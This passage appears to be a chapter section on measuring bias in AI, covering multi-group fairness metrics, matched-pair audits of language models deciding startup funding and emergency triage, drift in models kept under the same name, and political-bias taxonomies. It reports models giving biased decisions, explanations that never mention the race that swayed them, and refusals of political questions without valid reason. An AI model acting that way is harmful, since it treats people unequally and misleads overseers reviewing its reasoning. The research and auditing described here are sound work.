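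These studies show a demand for guidance, but none compares the choices people make with and without a tree. A useful test would give several teams the same case and check whether those with a tree chose metrics that matched the harms affected people cared about. Agreement between teams would not be enough to show that a tree helps, since it could lead them all to the same unsuitable metric. Amsterdam is a single case, so it cannot show this either. Another metric might have made the first model's bias look larger or smaller, but nothing suggests it would have prevented the reversal in the pilot.

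From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require developers of many high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. But the Act does not specify how to measure bias, according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026).

### More than two groups or outcomes

Ruf and Detyniecki limit their guide to two groups and two outcomes, and Amsterdam also compared its applicants two groups at a time. Such comparisons can miss differences between subgroups, such as the migrant women in De Zwart's warning. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of Dutch men, 20% of Dutch women, 20% of migrant men and 10% of migrant women, and the four groups are equally large. The false positive share is then 15% for each sex and each nationality, so neither comparison reveals a difference.

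Grazioso and colleagues treat every combination of characteristics as a separate group and report the largest gap between any two groups. The number of groups grows quickly with each added characteristic. Two sexes, four age bands and two categories of nationality make 16 groups. Amsterdam's pilot would have had an average of 100 applications per group, so chance alone could have produced a large gap.

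Outcomes can also have more than two categories. An investigation in Amsterdam could end in a rejection, a lower benefit or a request to correct the paperwork. Suppose a city pays 70% of men and 70% of women in full, reduces the benefit of 20% of men and 10% of women, and rejects the rest. Comparing only the rates of full payment shows no gap, although women are twice as likely as men to get nothing.

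To measure how much such simplification matters, Grazioso and colleagues extended several standard metrics to any number of outcomes and tested them on census data and on records of whether students graduated, dropped out or were still enrolled. Reducing the outcomes to yes or no usually made gaps look smaller, by up to about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the census data, they divided people into three classes by income and education. The shares of men and women predicted to be in a given class differed by up to 0.32, but an evaluator who only distinguished the low-income, low-education class from everyone else would have found a difference of 0.05.

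Part of this result follows from the method, because the full metric is the largest gap over all classes and each yes-or-no version covers only one class. An evaluator who tested all three versions of the census predictions would also have found the gap of 0.32. Testing all three versions would not have been enough for the student data, where the largest gap for equalised odds was 0.61 with all three outcomes but at most 0.45 in any yes-or-no version of the same predictions. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no version does not record which wrong outcome the model predicted, such as whether it predicted that a future graduate would drop out or remain enrolled.

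Independence and separation also conflict less when there are more than two outcomes. Grazioso and colleagues prove that informative predictions can then satisfy both, even when prevalence differs between groups, though only under rare conditions. For example, a welfare model might detect serious errors but treat correct applications and those with trivial mistakes the same. If two groups had the same share of serious errors but different shares of trivial mistakes, the model could flag equal shares of both groups and have the same error rates for each.

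## Diagnosing bias in language models that judge people

Amsterdam could ask experts to re-examine the applications its model flagged, which gave the city some basis for counting false positives. Organisations now also ask general language models questions about people. These models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A fund can ask such a model whether to invest in a startup, and a hospital can ask how urgently a patient needs care.

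Often no correct answer exists. For example, nobody can say how much a fund should have invested in an invented company, so false positive rates, true positive rates, calibration and AUC are undefined. An evaluator also has to convert the model's text output into a number or a category, and the same prompt (the text sent to the model) can produce different answers. The model usually runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change it after an evaluator has tested it.

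Evaluators therefore rely heavily on matched-pair tests, which give a model inputs that differ only in a group marker, such as a name, and compare the outputs. If Y(x, a) is the model's average output for case x with the marker of group a, the measured bias is the average over all cases of

Y(x, a) − Y(x, b).

The formula can be computed without labels. Economists used the method on human employers long before anyone applied it to language models. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, giving each a name that suggested a white or a Black applicant.

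### An audit of venture screening

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as investors. Each model read a pitch for a fictional language-learning tool and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founder's name and pronouns indicated gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The profile also named either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country.

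Three names for each combination of gender and origin brought the number of founders to 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216. Facchini submitted each founder 25 times, so one run of one model took 5,400 calls. The rounds took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and the last one added five pitches from other industries. Together, the rounds took 248,400 calls.

Facchini reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. In all 16 runs on the language-learning pitch, founders from elite universities received more money, with effects from 0.17 to 0.88, and women received more than men, with effects from 0.07 to 0.54. In the October round, founders from elite universities received more in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the difference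 was statistically significant in 33. The three combinations without a significant difference all involved OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol.

Facchini does not call the elite premium unfair. Education is not a protected characteristic, and a fund might have good economic reasons to consider it. The test shows that the university's name changed the amount, but the companies were invented, so there are no business results to show whether the models overvalued the university. The premium for women is easier to classify as a social bias because anti-discrimination rules usually protect gender.

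### The same name a year later

Of the four models from the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name in September 2026. The date in the name is supposed to identify a fixed version. The prompts were exactly the same in both years. The table gives the effects on the amount as Cohen's d, with the effects of origin measured relative to White American founders.

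| Effect | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
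| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A 2025 audit finding that the model favoured French founders would have been out of date a year later, because the effect had disappeared. The elite premium fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. It then barely moved in the five weeks before the October round, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the earlier fall.

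The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any one change in the table. A joint test of all nine changes gave a p-value of 0.005. But when Facchini treated the 36 names as the sample, rather than the thousands of calls, no single change remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The cause of the changes is unknown. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, but the outputs alone are not enough to rule out a different model under the same name.

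Google and Mistral had retired their 2025 models, and the platform Facchini had used to access DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it. Facchini compared each original model with its successor from the same provider.

| Provider | Elite premium, original | Elite premium, successor | Cohen's d, original | Cohen's d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
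| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

(Facchini measured both OpenAI models in September 2026 and the other originals a year before their successors.)

Every successor model still showed the premium, but whether it grew can depend on the unit of measurement. At OpenAI, the premium nearly doubled in euros while Cohen's d fell slightly. At Mistral, it shrank in euros while Cohen's d more than doubled, because the standard deviation of the amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000. The euro figure is probably the better measure of what a founder loses. Of the four changes in euros, only DeepSeek's remained significant after correction for all the comparisons.

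The DeepSeek models also differed in where the bias appeared. The gap in funding rates between elite and other founders rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts that funded founders received fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds.

Facchini concludes that the bias is a persistent property of the class of models, while the evidence applies to one model on one date. The data support this for the direction of the education and gender effects, but not for origin, where the premium for French names disappeared even though the model name stayed the same. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that different models' hiring biases are correlated and lead to unequal rates of exclusion across the market. A rejected applicant therefore has less to gain from applying to an employer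 that uses another provider's model.

The audit covers only one kind of decision, and nobody checked whether people associate the 36 names with the intended groups. Facchini also repeated each 2026 run only once, so the normal variation between runs is uncertain. The elite effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 within five weeks, though the model's name stayed the same.

These changes matter for regulation because a bias audit can still count as evidence after the model it tested has changed. New York City, for example, accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. According to Facchini, providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model, and they gave less than they had promised in both cases where a comparison was possible. Since October 8, 2026, Google has redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to its successor, which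 it disclosed in a changelog but not in the model's responses. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals, and requiring every response to include the version of the model that produced it.

### Emergency triage by teams of models

Hospitals record how urgent each emergency patient was, so researchers can run a matched-pair test and an accuracy test on the same models. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, ran both on 120 real emergency cases and found that the two tests gave conflicting results. They wrote versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race. A team of five copies of one model then assigned a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The copies answered separately and read one another's answers in two rounds of discussion, and a final step then produced one decision from their answers.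 Five models and four arrangements for who read whose answers made 20 kinds of team, and each judged every case three times.

Before any discussion, switching the patient's race from white to Black changed the triage level in 6% to 11% of readings, depending on the model. Most of the changes gave the Black patient more urgent care. For Llama, 99 changes went in that direction and 11 in the other. Phi-4 had the most even split, at 63 to 26. The final decisions favoured Black patients in all 20 kinds of team, by an average of 0.019 to 0.069 levels. A gap of 0.05 levels is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 up one level.

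An accuracy test would have missed this. On the 60 cases that the researchers compared with the hospital's recorded levels, each model's average error differed by at most 0.034 levels between the Black and white versions. Average error doesn't show whether answers were too high or too low. If the recorded level is 3, answers of 2 and 4 are equally wrong, but a patient rated 2 sees a doctor sooner than one rated 4.

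Discussion cannot remove a tendency that all members of a team share, although teams are supposed to average out individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang go further and report that every model had at least one arrangement that amplified the gap. This claim is weak because they count a gap as amplified if it grew or stayed the same. In one such case the gap rose from 0.044 to 0.047 levels, which equals a one-level change in one of 360 pairs of decisions. The average gap across the 20 kinds of team was 0.044 levels both before and after discussion. The 20 results are also not independent, because every team judged the same cases.

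Attempts to repair the final step failed. Adding an instruction to be fair, or deleting every word about race from what the final step read, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels, because the copies' triage levels already contained the difference. Asking each copy to correct its own bias raised the average gap from 0.044 to 0.071. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias either, since in a rerun with two of the models, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

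Wang, Wang and Yang recommend giving each copy a different version of the patient. When all five copies could read one another's answers, the difference between copies that saw a Black patient and copies that saw a white one was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in ordinary teams. However, this reduction partly measures how far discussion brought the copies into agreement. The final step used a text that left out race, so its decision could not depend on the version. Leaving race out of every copy's prompt is much simpler and also removed the gap, at about the same accuracy, but it would be less reliable in real records, where other details can reveal race.

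### What a matched pair leaves out

In a matched-pair test, both versions describe the same case, so differences in illness, income or prevalence cannot explain a gap in the results. The test is therefore better at establishing a cause than the comparisons of error rates in the earlier cases. But it shows only the effect of the marker that differs between the versions, and other markers for the same group can have different effects.

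In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They marked the user as Black or white with a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and calculated how much each marker changed the answer to every question. The changes correlated at about 0.98 between the Black and white versions of the same kind of marker, but at only 0.66 between different kinds of marker for the same group. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average gap between Black and white users, but dialect and explicit statements often did. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the gap depended on the marker.

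A marker can also carry unintended information. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched automatically for features that influence decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found known effects of gender and race, as well as effects of features that researchers had not thought to test, such as the formality of the writing. A test that changes a user's dialect may therefore partly measure a reaction to informal language. A model can also pass tests for a fixed list of markers and still be biased on others.

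Some pairs describe unlikely people. Facchini's design gives a Kurdish founder from Tsinghua the same weight as a White American founder from Harvard. If a model reacts unusually to rare combinations, the average effect may not apply to the founders a real fund would see.

In medicine, a difference within a pair can also be correct. A woman and a man with the same abdominal pain may need different tests because the woman might be pregnant. Wang, Wang and Yang therefore tested for sex bias using only cases in which they judged that the patient's sex should make no difference. Someone has to make that judgement before counting a difference as an error.

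Matched-pair tests' most serious omission is poor performance on real cases. A model that ignores group markers can still be less accurate for a group with more hard cases, as with the clear and cloudy X-rays. A matched-pair test would not detect this, because changing the marker does not make a case easier or harder. It also would not have detected the bias in the health-care score that underestimated Black patients' needs, because race was not one of that model's inputs.

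### Representations, probabilities and text

Besides choosing a test design, such as matched pairs, an evaluator has to decide what to measure in the model. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) classifies metrics by the part of the model's output or internal workings that they use.

| Class | What the metric uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-based | The lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside the model | Whether "engineer" is closer to "he" than to "she" |
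| Probability-based | The probabilities that the model assigns to words or answers | Whether a stereotyped sentence is more probable than its opposite |
| Generated-text-based | The text that the model writes | Whether stories about doctors are mostly about men |

*Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three ways to measure bias in generated text: counting words associated with each group, comparing words with a prepared list, and having another model judge the text.

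Each class of metric has drawn criticism. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (2024) cites six studies in which embedding-based scores did not correlate with bias in the tasks people use models for, and evidence that these scores depend heavily on the chosen test sentences. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) reports similar criticism of probability-based metrics and adds that a model used to judge text may introduce its own biases.

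The classification is useful for finding out which metrics can be computed for a model, because providers of closed models often withhold internal representations and sometimes probabilities. It is less useful for diagnosis, because two metrics in the same class can measure different biases and a matched-pair test can belong to any class. The method in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) does not fit neatly into one class, because it leaves race and gender out of the prompt, alters the model's internal representation of them and measures the effect on the decision.

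The apparent size of a bias can depend greatly on whether it is measured from a model's probabilities or its answers, much as it can depend on the choice of threshold. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six "decision models", language models that return a probability for each possible answer so that other software can act on the most probable one. For children's phrases that gave no clue to the writer's gender, one model assigned an average probability of 0.59 to "girl" rather than "boy". But when its top answer was either "girl" or "boy", it was "girl" 89% of the time. Always taking the top answer turns a small preference into a large one if the preference points the same way in most cases.

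Equal decisions can also hide unequal scores, so *AgentFairBench* (2026) collects both a yes-or-no decision and a score from models in hiring, lending and triage.

Acting only on a model's confident answers, as makers of decision models advise, can increase the share of answers that are biased. In Havinga's test, each question was about two people and the text did not contain the answer, so the correct response was "unknown". One model named a person 347 times, and 76% of these answers matched a stereotype. Applying the recommended confidence threshold left 212 of these answers, and 85% of them matched a stereotype. The threshold removed roughly a third of the stereotyped answers but about 60% of the others.

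### Whether stereotype tests predict decisions

Tests of stereotypes are popular because they take few resources to run and work on any model. Most of the evidence suggests, however, that models with stronger stereotypes do not reliably make more biased decisions, so these tests are not a good substitute for testing decisions.

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three standard tests of gender-occupation bias with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises. The model that ranked least biased of the seven on a standard test was least biased on the realistic task only as often as chance would predict. The realistic tasks can produce representational harms, but they do not involve decisions about people.

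Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, studied decisions more directly, using ten models and two tasks in which candidates competed for limited places. Metrics based on average gaps or on distances between score distributions did not reliably capture the differences in who was selected. Suppose four applicants from one group all score 5, and four from another score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The gap between the group averages is zero, but if there are two places, the second group gets both.

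Havinga found that TypeSafe's Jev passed a stereotype test but still made biased decisions. Jev never named either person in the ambiguous questions about gender, which is a perfect result. In a separate test, Havinga changed only the gender in 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. Jev was one of five models that gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer. These effects were small, averaging no more than 1.5 percentage points. Changing a man to a woman altered 34 to 110 of the 3,150 top answers, depending on the model.

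Some evidence does link a model's word associations to its decisions. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) asked models to associate words with social groups and then to make related decisions. The associations predicted the decisions better than embedding-based scores did. But the researchers measured this by putting both tasks in a single prompt, so a model's associations could have influenced its decision. A separate stereotype test might not predict decisions as well.

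Reviews of the research also describe mixed findings. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that many of the negative results came from older types of models and from tasks unlike automated decision-making. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes part of the conflict to studies measuring stereotypes and their effects with different metrics, and proposes using the same metric for both.

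A model's measured bias also depends on the format of the question. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, a study from the company Enkrypt AI, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models seven kinds of task about the same groups. When asked to choose between groups for a position, GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the prompts but chose the stereotyped option every time it answered. When asked to complete sentences, it refused 2% and matched the stereotype 57% of the time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models resist stereotypes when a test is obvious and reproduce them when it is not. But GPT-5.4-mini's answers were more stereotyped on the more obvious test, so these figures support reporting refusals separately but not the paper's general conclusion.

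Good results on older tests may also be weak evidence that current models are unbiased. *StereoTales* (2026) found substantial bias in models' open-ended stories, even though models now score close to the maximum on traditional benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's decisions are biased should test those decisions.

### When equal treatment is the error

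All the matched-pair tests above count a difference between groups as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that treating groups alike is sometimes a mistake. For example, American law subjects only men to compulsory military service. A synagogue may require its executive director to be Jewish, and an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that gave the same answer for every group would pass a matched-pair test on these questions but get the law wrong.

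Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They also divided benchmarks by what makes an answer correct. Descriptive questions have a factual answer, such as which occupations employ few women. Normative questions depend on values, such as who should benefit from affirmative action. Correlation tests only look for associations, for instance by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". They don't specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be.

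They then built eight benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative. Each has 1,000 questions for which the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 for which it treats them alike. Let A be the number of questions of the first type on which a model picks the right group, and F the number of the second type on which it wrongly picks either group. The two metrics are

difference awareness = A / 1,000, and contextual awareness = A / (A + F).

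Difference awareness works like a true positive rate, and contextual awareness like positive predictive value. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness. If a model never distinguished between groups, its difference awareness would be 0 and its contextual awareness would be undefined.

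Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. Prompts to avoid bias usually lowered a model's difference awareness, even on factual questions. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when given such a prompt. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where none were appropriate.

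People can dispute the values behind the normative benchmarks. One rests on the view that occupations in which a disadvantaged group is underrepresented should try harder to include it, and another on the view that some people should avoid wearing certain cultural dress. Someone who rejects these values would see a low score as a sign of fairness. Wang, Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. They also note that half the benchmarks are specific to the United States and that multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does in ordinary use.

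Like positive predictive value, contextual awareness depends on prevalence, which here is the share of questions that call for a distinction. A model with an error rate of 20% on both types of question would score 0.80 on the balanced benchmark, but 0.31 if a tenth of the questions called for a distinction.

The wording of the prompt can also have a large effect. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with 22 versions of the prompt. The model's difference awareness ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 on the benchmark for choosing the more harmful of two phrases, but only from 0.85 to 0.90 on the one about occupations. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) examines whether models score low because they lack the relevant principle or because they rely on a simpler rule. A new prompt seems more likely to correct the second fault.

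### Five kinds of political bias

Political bias is even harder to test against a correct answer because people disagree about what a balanced reply looks like. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) deals with this by dividing political bias into five kinds and scoring each one separately.

| Kind | What the model does | Frequency in OpenAI's results |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's political viewpoint | Rare |
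| User escalation | Repeats and amplifies the user's political stance | Among the three most common |
| Personal political expression | Presents a political opinion as its own | Among the three most common |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasises one legitimate viewpoint and neglects others | Among the three most common |
| Political refusal | Declines a political question without a valid reason | Rare |

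OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Its GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers on each kind of bias and gave an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was greatest on charged questions, especially liberal ones.

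This taxonomy avoids mixing causes with harms, a weakness of many of the lists in earlier sections. OpenAI derived its categories from patterns in actual answers, and each category is also an instruction to the grader. A high score for personal opinions suggests a different correction from a high score for refusals. The categories do not identify what in training produced a pattern, and a sentence can belong to more than one category.

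*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) took inspiration from OpenAI's scheme but used four categories of bias: ignoring trade-offs, slanted framing, selective use of facts, and moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. Selective use of facts closely matches OpenAI's asymmetric coverage, but there is no category for refusals. When each category defines a measurement, the results leave out any bias that has no category. A model that answered questions from one side and refused those from the other could therefore do badly under OpenAI's scheme and well under this one.

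The grader may also be biased. A news article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that GPT-5 is grading answers from GPT-5, although its training data contained political opinions. If the grader and the model it grades share a slant, the grader may accept slanted answers as neutral, just as labels from biased raters can hide the bias of a toxicity classifier. OpenAI checked the grader, but against reference answers that OpenAI had written itself. People can judge the answers instead. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. Such ratings measure whether people trust an answer, not whether it is accurate.

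Grading each answer separately can also miss unequal treatment. A model might write a warm tribute to a politician from one party and a dutiful one to a politician from the other, and neither text would look biased on its own. Anthropic instead uses paired prompts to check whether a model responds differently to comparable requests from opposite sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also has a grader compare answers on paired topics, and records whether any bias favours the left or the right. OpenAI's scores for asymmetric coverage and personal opinions do not indicate which side a bias favours, so two models with opposite slants could receive the same score.

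OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show any political bias. That percentage is of all responses, including those to requests for recipes or code, and OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that up to 10% of the political responses were biased.
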